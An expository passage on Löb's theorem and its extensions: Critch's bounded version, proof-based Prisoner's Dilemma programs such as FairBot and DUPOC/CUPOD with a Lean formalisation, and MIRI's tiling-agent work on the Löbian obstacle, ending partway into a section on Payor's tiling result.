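A smaller addition has the same effect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post constructs a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "PA with A as an extra axiom is consistent". PA + A then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes A.

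Löb's proof fails for PA+1, and a puzzle in Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) helps explain why. By the deduction theorem, if PA with an extra assumption H proves C, then PA alone proves H → C. In the puzzle, Yudkowsky applies this to Löb's theorem and obtains (□C → C) → C for every C. A conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so every sentence without a proof would be true, including 2 = 1.

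Löb's theorem requires □C → C to be a theorem of PA, and the mistake is to treat it as an assumption. Under that assumption, Löb's argument can still derive L at line 8, but the step to □L ("PA proves L") at line 9 fails. L now depends on the assumption, so PA alone has not proved it and the first derivability condition does not apply. PA+1 stays consistent for the same reason. Its proofs may use the new axioms, but the □ in those axioms refers only to proofs in PA. In Self-PA, □ also covers proofs that use the new axioms, so line 9 is valid.

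### Is Yudkowsky's summary right?

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* opens with the claim that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". In 2023, a reader of the Sequences, the essay series that includes the guide, objected in the forum question *Why do the Sequences say ...?* that the theorem does not state this. The reader substituted a false sentence for P in Löb's theorem and found no contradiction.

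PA proves Löb's theorem about itself and remains consistent, so the theorem alone yields no contradiction. A contradiction requires the further premise that the system proves □P → P for every P. A reply by Victor Novikov adds this premise and derives the contradiction. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves every sentence, including both P and ¬P. The objector is therefore right that Yudkowsky's sentence does not state Löb's theorem. But the sentence does follow from the theorem, provided that "assert its own soundness" means proving every instance of □P → P and that the system meets the derivability conditions, which some weak arithmetics do not.

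A commenter on the guide objected to the word "soundness" because a formal system manipulates symbols and has no access to truth. The commenter is right that the schema □P → P contains no truth predicate; it stands in for a statement that PA cannot express. But changing the word would not let PA certify itself, since PA, if consistent, cannot prove even the instance for ⊥, which requires no notion of truth.

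The summary has two weaknesses. The word "becoming" suggests that a good system goes bad when it makes a certain assertion, but PA never changes, and adding axioms to it creates a different system. The summary also leaves out most of Löb's result, which is that PA cannot prove any nontrivial instance of reflection, let alone the whole principle.

Aatu Koskensilta, another respondent to the 2023 question, argues against a common explanation of these results, that systems like PA lack some capacity for self-reflection. If they did, one could add what was missing as an axiom. The sentence A above adds an assertion of consistency in this way, without any supporting argument, and the resulting system is inconsistent.

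### Does accepting PA commit one to its soundness?

A mathematician who accepts the axioms of PA presumably believes that they are true and that logic preserves truth. It seems she should then also accept that PA proves only truths, although PA does not prove this. Gödel argued similarly in a 1951 lecture that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct perceives with the same certainty that they are consistent. He concluded that such a person cannot also hold that the axioms contain all of mathematics, because they do not prove her mathematical insight that they are consistent.

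Philosophers call the general claim the implicit commitment thesis. In Walter Dean's 2015 formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is also committed to further statements that the theory can express but not prove. Colclough (2024) explains that the thesis is controversial because it conflicts with several well-known positions in the philosophy of mathematics, each of which holds that one may rationally accept some particular theory and nothing beyond its logical consequences. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA marks the limit of what one can establish from an understanding of the natural numbers alone. Edward Nelson doubted even that exponentiation is always defined and accepted only systems much weaker than PA.

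Łełyk and Nicolai try to derive the commitment from two modest principles:

- **Invariance:** if one can efficiently convert every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a weak arithmetic proves this, then the commitments of the first theory are among those of the second.
- **Reflection:** if a weak arithmetic proves that all the sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are axioms of a theory, then accepting the theory commits one to "for every x, F(x)".

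The argument uses the small reflection principle: for each number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems. By the argument's reflection principle, whoever accepts the enlarged list is committed to the general statement "for every n, if n codes a proof of P, then P". By invariance, whoever accepts PA has the same commitment. The general statement amounts to □P → P, and a version of the argument with numerical variables gives uniform reflection.

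Neither principle has this effect on its own. Invariance holds trivially if a theory's commitments are just its theorems. The reflection principle alone adds nothing to theories whose axioms come from a simple schema, as PA's do. Together they have the effect because invariance allows one to replace the usual axioms with a list designed to trigger the reflection principle. Someone who wants to stop at PA can object that she accepted PA because its usual axioms are evident, while the new list, although it has the same theorems, contains sentences about proofs that nobody would have chosen as a starting point. The derivation shows what she has to reject without showing that rejecting it is irrational.

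Nicolai and Piazza look for a middle position in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*. In their account, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed set of minimal soundness requirements. They argue that even those who treat a particular theory as self-justifying can accept these requirements. Brauer defends the original thesis in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, using an argument from mathematical certainty, a notion Gödel also relied on. He also replies to Dean's criticism.

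The thesis needs some restriction in any case. Presburger arithmetic is complete, so it has no unprovable statements of the required kind for anyone to be committed to. PA + □⊥ is consistent but refutes its own consistency. The thesis would commit anyone who accepted it to that consistency, and so to a contradiction. A defender can reply that nobody should accept PA + □⊥, because the axiom □⊥ is false. But this reply makes the system's acceptability depend on truth rather than formal consistency.

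*On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) gives reflection a role in the meaning of arithmetic. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that the meaning of an expression consists in its use. This is hard to maintain for "number" if a fixed set of axioms has to describe its use, because incompleteness means that no such set captures all the truths about numbers. Dummett therefore needed a principle for extending any given set of axioms, and the paper identifies that principle with the reflection schema. On this view, someone who moves from PA to PA+1 is still using the concept of number she started with.

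## A checker with limited resources: Critch's bounded theorem

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of every finite length. □P is true if P has a proof, even one too long for any computer to store. Real checkers stop after finitely many steps. If a program rejects every file of more than a billion characters, its certificate only needs to cover proofs within that limit. A checker can prove this more modest certificate for any single limit, though the proof may be long. But for a certificate that covers all limits at once, a theorem that Andrew Critch proved in 2016 gives nearly the same result as Löb's.

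### One limit at a time

For any number k, let □_k P be the arithmetical sentence "P has a proof in T of at most k characters". This counts characters rather than lines because a single line can be any length. Only finitely many strings have at most k characters, so a program can decide whether □_k P is true by running the checker on each of them, and that calculation can be written out as a proof in T.

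For any fixed limit N, T proves □_N P → P for every sentence P. The reasoning is the same as for the small reflection principle, except that the proof covers all strings of at most N characters instead of one candidate proof. When P is 0 = 1, this means T proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1 within N characters. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because □_N does not satisfy the derivability conditions. For example, if the shortest proofs of P → Q and P are each exactly N characters long, joining them gives a proof of Q that is over the limit.

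The price is the length of the certificate's own proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters and N = 100, the exhaustive check runs through about 10¹⁷⁰ strings. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T could do better. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no proof in T of length at most n ends in a contradiction". Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what logicians know about the shortest proof of Con_T(n) in T:

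- Friedman showed that its length is at least n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T.
- Pudlák showed in 1986 that a length polynomial in n is enough for many systems, including PA and the usual axioms of set theory.
- Some proof formats let a proof give a name to an object that it has shown to exist. For these, the lower bound rises to about n/log² n, and for many systems with finitely many axioms the upper bound falls to a constant multiple of n.

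The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's sentence, "I have no proof of length at most n". If this sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and T could prove that it was false by checking the proof, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the sentence is therefore true, and all its proofs are longer than n. T can derive the sentence from Con_T(n) in a fairly short proof, so a very short proof of Con_T(n) would give the sentence a proof of length at most n, which is impossible.

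Pudlák proved the upper bound by restricting the usual soundness argument, which needs a truth predicate for all sentences. A proof of length n contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If T proved "for every n, Con_T(n)", substituting a number for n would give a proof of each instance. Writing n in binary takes about log n digits, so these proofs would have length around log n. For large n, this is less than the n^ε that Friedman's bound requires.

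T can still prove that all the finite certificates exist. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a procedure that computes a proof Dₙ of Con_T(n) in time polynomial in n, and a weak theory of arithmetic proves that every Dₙ is a correct proof in T. So T proves "for every n, T proves Con_T(n)" but not "for every n, Con_T(n)". Some logicians would accept such a family of proofs as a proof of consistency.

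Whether a finite certificate persuades a reader depends on which principles the reader accepts. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a doubter called Ulphia, who finds statements about all proofs meaningless but understands "the shortest contradiction in PA has more than n symbols". A proof of this for a very large n, from principles she accepts, would persuade her that looking for a contradiction is pointless. Pudlák's short proofs use PA itself, which she has no reason to trust yet. Pudlák and others conjecture that if she accepts only a much weaker system, the proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. Any proof that someone could show her would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

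Nobody has proved this conjecture, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture of computer science. A related conjecture is that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + Con_T, the system T with its own consistency as an extra axiom. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus a weaker consistency statement. Monroe (2026) proves a general result for sound systems S that have finitely many axioms and can encode sequences. If a weak arithmetic proves that adding a true sentence φ to S preserves consistency, then S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S + φ.

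### The certificate for all limits

Suppose a user can adjust a checker's limit k and has a claim p(k) to check at each setting. The user wants one proof that the checker is reliable at every setting: for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem is about certificates of this kind. He published it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) while working on the mathematics of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

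The theorem needs a bound on the length of the proofs T uses to verify its own proofs. Critch calls this bound the expansion function, E. If P has a proof of k characters, then T has a proof of □_k P with at most E(k) characters. That proof encodes the steps of checking the original as numbers, so it should be longer. T must also be able to prove that □_k P implies that □_k P has a proof of at most E(k) characters. These two requirements are the first and third derivability conditions with bounds on proof length added.

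The theorem is as follows. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be an increasing computable function. Suppose that

T proves: for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where □_f(k) means provability within f(k) characters, and suppose that f grows faster than E(O(log k)). Then there is a threshold k̂ such that

T proves: for all k > k̂, p(k).

The growth condition means that for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c log k). Without such a condition the theorem would be false. Suppose f(k) is the same number N for every k, and p(k) is always 0 = 1. The hypothesis then says that T has no proof of 0 = 1 within N characters, which is provable, but the conclusion that T proves 0 = 1 is false.

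If p(k) is the same sentence P for every k, and f(k) = k, the hypothesis amounts to the ordinary □P → P, and the theorem reduces to Löb's. The theorem covers new cases when the claim changes with the limit, such as a claim about a program whose code contains the limit.

### Where the proof spends its characters

The proof follows the ten lines of Löb's proof while also tracking the length of proofs. Critch first chooses two functions, g and h. The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k), and h lies between E(g(k)) and f(k). The growth condition on f ensures that both functions exist.

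Critch replaces Löb's sentence L, which means "if L is provable, then S", with a formula L(k) that means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". In the lines below, L, p, f, g and h are short for L(k), p(k), f(k), g(k) and h(k). Each line is a theorem of T for all sufficiently large k, and c is a constant that may change from line to line.

1. L ↔ (□_g L → p), by the construction of L.
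2. If □_g L, then □_g L → p has a proof of at most g + c log k characters. T takes the proof of L and adds the instance of line 1 for the number k. Writing that number costs about log k characters.
3. If □_g L, then □_g L has a proof of at most h characters, because h exceeds E(g).
4. If □_g L, then p has a proof of at most g + h + c log k characters, which consists of the proofs in lines 2 and 3 with p added at the end.
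5. □_g L → □_f p, because f exceeds that sum.
6. □_f p → p, the hypothesis.
7. □_g L → p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □_g L. Line 8 is a single statement about all large k, and its proof has some fixed length M. The instance for a particular k therefore has a proof of at most M + c log k characters, and g eventually exceeds this.
10. p, from lines 7 and 9.

Most of the proof's length comes from line 3, where T verifies a proof from within. Line 9 is the reason g must grow faster than log k. A single general proof yields L(k) for each k with almost no added length, so the proof of L(k) fits within its own limit once k is large enough. As in Löb's proof, no line assumes that T is sound. The theorem still applies to a checker that never errs and also stops on time.

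### A budget of a million characters

Critch suggests taking g as the geometric mean of log k and f(k), and h as the geometric mean of g(k) and f(k), with adjustments for E. Suppose that k = 2²⁰, that f(k) = k, and that E is linear with its constants ignored, so that verifying a proof takes as many characters as the proof itself. The budget is then:

| Quantity | How it arises | Characters |
|---|---|---|
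| log k | binary digits needed for k | about 20 |
| g(k) | √(20 × 2²⁰) | 4,579 |
| h(k) | √(4,579 × 2²⁰) | 69,292 |
| g(k) + h(k) | length of the proof of p(k), apart from terms in log k | 73,871 |
| f(k) | the limit | 1,048,576 |

The proof of p(k) uses about 7% of the limit, and that share shrinks as k grows. Since h is 15 times g, E could multiply lengths by up to 15 and line 3 would still fit.

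But the theorem may not apply yet at k = 2²⁰, because line 9 also requires the fixed proof of length M to fit within g(k), which is 4,579 characters here. That proof contains the facts about coding and provability that lines 1 to 4 rely on, including a fully formal version of the dozen pages behind the third derivability condition. So the threshold k̂ is probably much higher than a million. The theorem guarantees that k̂ exists but doesn't give its value.

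### How cheap must self-verification be?

The preprint leaves E unspecified and places the condition on f. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents the result as applying to formal verification software and theorem provers. Its proof makes four assumptions about the proof system, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The system must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, introduce abbreviations, and verify a proof of length n with another proof whose length is at most a constant times n.

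If E is linear, as the last assumption requires, then E(O(log k)) is the same as O(log k), so f only has to grow faster than log k. A faster-growing E can make the condition much harder to meet. If verification made proofs exponentially longer, with E(n) = 2ⁿ, then E(c log k) would be k^c. The limit f(k) = k would be too small, and the theorem would not apply to a checker that searches up to k characters. The theorem's practical reach therefore depends on how efficiently a system can describe its own proofs.

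Duclaux and colleagues replace the linear assumption with a theorem. They prove that a particular system, PA with two extra constants, can verify a proof of length n by a proof whose length is polynomial in n, of degree 16. This is enough because the argument needs self-verification only for proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k. However, even with all constants ignored, (log k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 2¹⁰⁹, a number with 33 digits. Degree 16 is only an upper bound, and the verifying proofs may be much shorter, but the bound they prove leaves the threshold far above the size of a real file.

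### FairBot meets its copy

Critch wanted the theorem for a problem in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard theory predicts that both defect.

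The prediction can change when the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by switching to another program. But a program that differs by one irrelevant character doesn't count as a copy. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead of comparing source code. Their best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

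Two FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if p is provable, so □p → p follows from its definition, and hence p is provable. Critch pointed out in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, that this FairBot cannot exist, because it has to decide whether a sentence is provable with no limit on the length of the proof, and no program can do that for every sentence. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) reports that some readers doubted for this reason whether the results would carry over to finite computations. Many of Critch's acquaintances expected that they would, but he writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and suspected that the claim might be hard to write up because it was false.

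The bounded program, FairBot_k, looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the program's code and renames it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". The program goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and runs a proof checker on each. This search is finite, but for a useful value of k it would take too long for any machine to finish.

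Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch reports in his 2016 preprint that the dozens of mathematicians he had asked about this case all either guessed wrongly or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Many people expect both copies to defect because a proof of cooperation would seem to have to follow one program's search for a proof about the other's search, and so on without end, which would not fit in k characters.

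Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. This follows from the code, and T can prove it, so T proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k, which is the hypothesis of Critch's theorem with f(k) = k. By the theorem, T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. T is sound, so p(k) is true for these k, and because FairBot_k cooperates only when its search succeeds, a proof of at most k characters must exist. The argument avoids the regress by using the sentence L(k), which refers to its own provability, instead of simulating the two searches.

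FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as its proof system is sound. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound system has no such proof about a defector. An error in the proof system could lead FairBot to cooperate with a defector.

The two programs need not be copies. Critch calls an agent G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, no longer than a certain limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit may increase with the length of the opponent's code, at a rate given by a function G. Two such agents cooperate when their limits are large enough. The argument takes "both agents cooperate" as the claim. A short proof of this claim contains a short proof that each agent cooperates, so both agents find the proof they need and cooperate, which makes the claim true.

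### When passing the check makes the claim true

FairBot is a checker that acts on its verdict, and the claim it checks is about the effect of that action, so □_k p(k) → p(k) is provable. For an ordinary claim, such as that a sorting program always returns its list in order, finding a proof does not change the program. T can then prove the certificate for all k only by proving the claim.

When passing the check makes the claim true, the check can pass and its verdict will be correct, but the pass is not independent evidence for the claim. With a limit of ten characters on proof length, no proof fits, so both FairBots defect and "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is false. With a large enough limit, the same claim is true. The verdict is correct in both cases, but the result of the search determines whether the claim is true. Similarly, if depositors leave their money in a bank because an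 inspector has declared it solvent, the declaration can be correct even if the inspector learned nothing from the accounts. A forum post, *Comparing Payor & Löb*, describes the Löb-style strategy as "make (good) beliefs imply reality".

Löb's theorem does not require the "good" in that description. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters still cooperates, because even the simplest proof is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".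 A proof that they will defect makes them defect, so by Critch's theorem there is such a proof.

The program DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect", and defects if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program, although Critch and colleagues had thought it would cooperate with one that always cooperates. If DIMCID finds the proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false, and a conditional with a false first half is true. A proof of the conditional would therefore make it true whatever the opponent does, and the bounded theorem then guarantees that DIMCID finds such a proof. Because the check passes for every opponent, it gives no information about any of them.

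### A machine-checked version

Errors like the one about DIMCID are easy to make, because such arguments require keeping track of several self-referring searches and their limits at once. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. About 96,000 of those lines establish that the system can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead and can prove that it can. Critch's published argument assumed a stronger form of this step.

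The human authors wrote the definitions and the statements of the theorems, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. This does not affect the proofs' validity, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every one of them. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions capture what the authors meant, so a reader has to judge that for ten definitions and for the library of mathematical logic that the project builds on.

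Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit k. One of the formalised theorems shows that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. The proof uses a symmetry of the formal system. The system has two extra constants, which stand for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and its axioms state that one of them is 0 and the other is 1 without settling which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length.

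DUPOC looks for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". Exchanging the two actions swaps the two programs, so this sentence becomes "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD looks for. The two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which its soundness rules out. So both fail, and each program takes its default action.

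Both sentences are then true, but neither has a proof within the limit k. Raising k does not help, because the sentences are about programs that contain k, so they change with it. Since the proof depends on the symmetry, it settles the question for this system but not for every extension of PA that Critch and colleagues allowed.

CUPOD finds no proof that DUPOC defects, even though DUPOC does defect, because that defection results from a failed search. Only a successful search leaves a short certificate, which is the proof it found. Duclaux and colleagues show that no system can certify all its failed searches within the same limit. For example, a program could look, within k characters, for a proof that it will defect against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound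 system therefore has no such proof within k characters, so the program does defect against itself.

In some other pairings, whether a proof of failure fits within the limit depends on whether the system can prove the finite consistency statement Con_T(n) in about n symbols. Friedman's lower bound of n^ε and Pudlák's polynomial upper bound leave this question open. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in the formalisation, 69 have a proved outcome, and the other nine depend on this question.

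The difficulty affects PrudentBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit opponents that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, the second condition requires the opponent's search in PA to fail, and PA cannot prove that failure without proving its own consistency. The original PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in PA+1, which proves that PA is consistent. The bounded version has to prove, within k characters, that a k-character search fails. Two copies of bounded PrudentBot cooperate if such proofs fit within the limit and defect otherwise, but nobody yet knows whether they fit.

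## An agent that must approve its successor by proof

FairBot looks for a proof about an opponent that already exists. In the 2013 MIRI draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a program that needs a proof before it builds another program or rewrites itself. They asked when such an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does. If it can, the agent "tiles", meaning that its design repeats from one generation to the next, like a tile across a floor.

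### The sentence the agent has to prove

The agent has a theory T and a goal, expressed by a sentence G. It takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. Suppose the agent runs a dam, and G means "the town below the dam never floods". Before it opens a gate, it must find a proof in T of "if I open this gate, the town never floods". If it finds none, it leaves the gates alone, which T proves to be safe.

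The agent now considers handing the dam over to a successor that has the same goal, the same rule and the same T but finds proofs faster. To keep things simple, the successor will take only one action. Let b mean "the agent hands over the dam". The agent needs a proof in T of

b → G

T can prove from the successor's code that the successor obeys the rule. So T proves that after a handover the successor takes some action c for which c → G has a proof:

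b → for some action c, c and □(c → G)

To get from here to G, T has to remove the □. For every action c open to the successor, it needs

□(c → G) → (c → G)

This is the instance of reflection for c → G, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves c → G. T proves c → G when c is leaving the gates alone, but not when c is opening all the gates at once, which would flood the town, unless T can show in some other way that the successor won't open them all.

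Yet the successor would do no harm, because it opens all the gates only if T proves that this keeps the town dry, and T, being sound, proves nothing false. This argument is correct, but it uses the soundness of T, which T cannot prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the missing trust as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true. The same obstacle arises if the successor is an exact copy instead of a faster agent, or if the agent has to prove today that its own decision tomorrow will serve the goal.

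The agent could instead work out in advance what its successor will do. If T can prove by calculation that the successor's search ends with the gates shut, it doesn't need reflection. But the agent would then have to do all of its successor's thinking. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this point in a 2015 technical report on what they call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are, so it has to reason about them in abstract terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't predict its moves in detail but knew how it searched and concluded from this that it was trying to win. In the tiling model, this principle means that the successor's actions may appear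 in proofs only inside quantifiers, such as "for some action c".

### Theories that weaken with each successor

The obvious repair uses the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, in which each theory adds reflection for the one before. Call its members T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Suppose an agent with T₃ considers a successor with T₂:

1. The successor takes an action c only if T₂ proves c → G.
2. T₃ has the axiom "if T₂ proves c → G, then c → G".
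3. So T₃ proves that G holds whichever action the successor takes.

If the successor has finitely many possible actions, finitely many of these axioms are enough. The agent with T₃ can therefore hand over the dam, and its successor can in turn approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The line ends there because an agent with PA cannot approve another agent that relies on PA. PA proves the reflection principle for any finite part of its own axioms, so an agent with PA could approve a successor with less than PA, but each successor would still be weaker than the last.

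A longer line of successors requires the first agent to have a stronger theory. An agent that has all the Tₙ combined can approve a successor with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows a million more generations. But it has to choose some number, and each later generation must have a lower one. Starting further along the ordinals only postpones this choice, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The repair also gives the strongest theory to the first agent, although its successors were meant to improve on it.

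### A chain with no last theory

In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent, even though no sequence of ordinals can descend forever. One such construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and assumes that ZFC is consistent.

Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(k+1) be PA plus the axiom "PA(k) is consistent". The theory Sₙ is PA with a single extra axiom:

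If m is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC, then PA(m − n) is consistent.

(If m is smaller than n, m − n means 0.) If ZFC is consistent, there is no such m, so the axiom is trivially true. The proof in Sₙ that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent has two cases.

- **ZFC has a contradiction.** Let m be its smallest code number. A calculation rules out every number up to n, so m is larger than n. By the extra axiom, PA(m − n) is consistent. This theory has the axiom that PA(m − n − 1) is consistent, and it can confirm by calculation that m is the right number. It therefore proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ proves, so Sₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
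- **ZFC has no contradiction.** ZFC proves that the axioms of Sₙ₊₁ are true of the natural numbers, and hence that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Sₙ₊₁ did have a contradiction, ZFC could verify it by calculation and would contradict itself.

Consistency is enough for the dam, as it was for Goldbach's conjecture, because a calculation can confirm any flood, at least in a world simple enough to calculate. An agent that uses S₀ can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₂, and so on without end.

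PA can verify each link separately, but it cannot prove that they all hold. Suppose PA did prove that every Sₙ proves the consistency of Sₙ₊₁, and let Q mean "every Sₙ is inconsistent". If PA proved Q, every Sₙ would prove it too, since each contains PA. Every Sₙ would then prove that Sₙ₊₁ is both consistent and inconsistent, so every Sₙ would be inconsistent, which is Q. PA could carry out this argument, so it would prove □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem it would then prove Q, and every Sₙ would be inconsistent. In the chain above, the proof for each n depends on checking the numbers up to n. A single proof for all n would need to assume that ZFC is consistent.

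### Leaving the button to the next agent

Other goals require something to happen eventually, and for these the consistency of the successor's theory is not enough. Suppose somebody has to press a button, no matter which day, and a new agent takes over each morning. Each agent presses the button unless its theory proves that a later agent will.

Let the theories be U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, and suppose that each proves every instance of reflection for the next. On day n, the agent can reason in Uₙ as follows:

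1. Tomorrow's agent either presses the button or does not.
2. If it does, a later agent than today's presses the button.
3. If it does not, Uₙ₊₁ proves that a still later agent will press it. By reflection for Uₙ₊₁, a still later agent will.
4. In both cases a later agent presses the button.

Today's agent therefore does not press the button. The same reasoning applies every day, so nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in 2013. Every Uₙ has proved something false, so none of the theories is sound. The paradox thus shows that if a program can list the theories in an infinite chain and each proves full reflection for the next, they cannot all be sound. This limit does not apply to the chain S₀, S₁, S₂, because its theories prove only consistency.

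The outcome is different if all the agents share one consistent theory T. If a later agent presses the button, then some later agent's search for a proof must fail. A search in T can fail only if T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. So if T proved that a later agent will press the button, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The first agent therefore finds no proof and presses the button.

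Fallenstein and Soares discussed the two difficulties together in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). In their model, an agent that naively trusts its successors can put off an important task forever, but without that trust it cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

### Parametric polymorphism

One partial solution lets every agent in the line use the same theory. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where it refers to code that works unchanged for many types of data. We add to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. The theory Tκ has, for every formula φ, the axiom

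If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axioms refer to provability in Tκ itself, like those of Self-PA, but Tκ is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are all true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, because Tκ's theorems hold when κ is n. Since n is κ − 1, this is what the axiom requires.

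Löb's theorem still applies to Tκ, which stays within the theorem's limit because each use of the axiom lowers κ by one. If Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then P", the axiom yields only "if κ > 1, then P". For a sentence P that does not mention κ, Tκ proves that if κ > 0, then □P → P, but it does not prove that κ > 0.

To use Tκ at the dam, we change the rule so that an agent takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action keeps the town dry for the next κ days, counting today. Suppose the agent hands over the dam tonight, and Tκ proves that the town stays dry today.

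1. Tomorrow's agent acts only if Tκ proves that its action keeps the town dry for κ days from tomorrow.
2. If κ > 0, it follows by the axiom that the town stays dry for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
3. Together with today, that makes κ days from today.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

The handover and every later one satisfy the rule, with no loss of strength. Because Tκ's theorems hold for every value of κ, the town stays dry for any number of days.

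In this way, the agents can prove that the town stays dry for κ days, but not that it never floods. We have to take the final step, from every value of κ to all time, from outside the system. The device also makes the agents impatient. Suppose the goal is to press a button within κ days, with κ = 0 meaning today. A proof in Tκ must also hold for κ = 0, so the agent must press the button at once. This prevents procrastination, but it also forbids waiting a day for a good reason.

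By the end of 2014, the obstacle was no longer a complete barrier. That December, MIRI (2014) released Soares's report *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, which starts from Fallenstein and Soares's finding that certain proof-based agents can tile.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) proposes changing what the agent has to prove about its successor. It describes a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The program and all its successors should take the chocolate.

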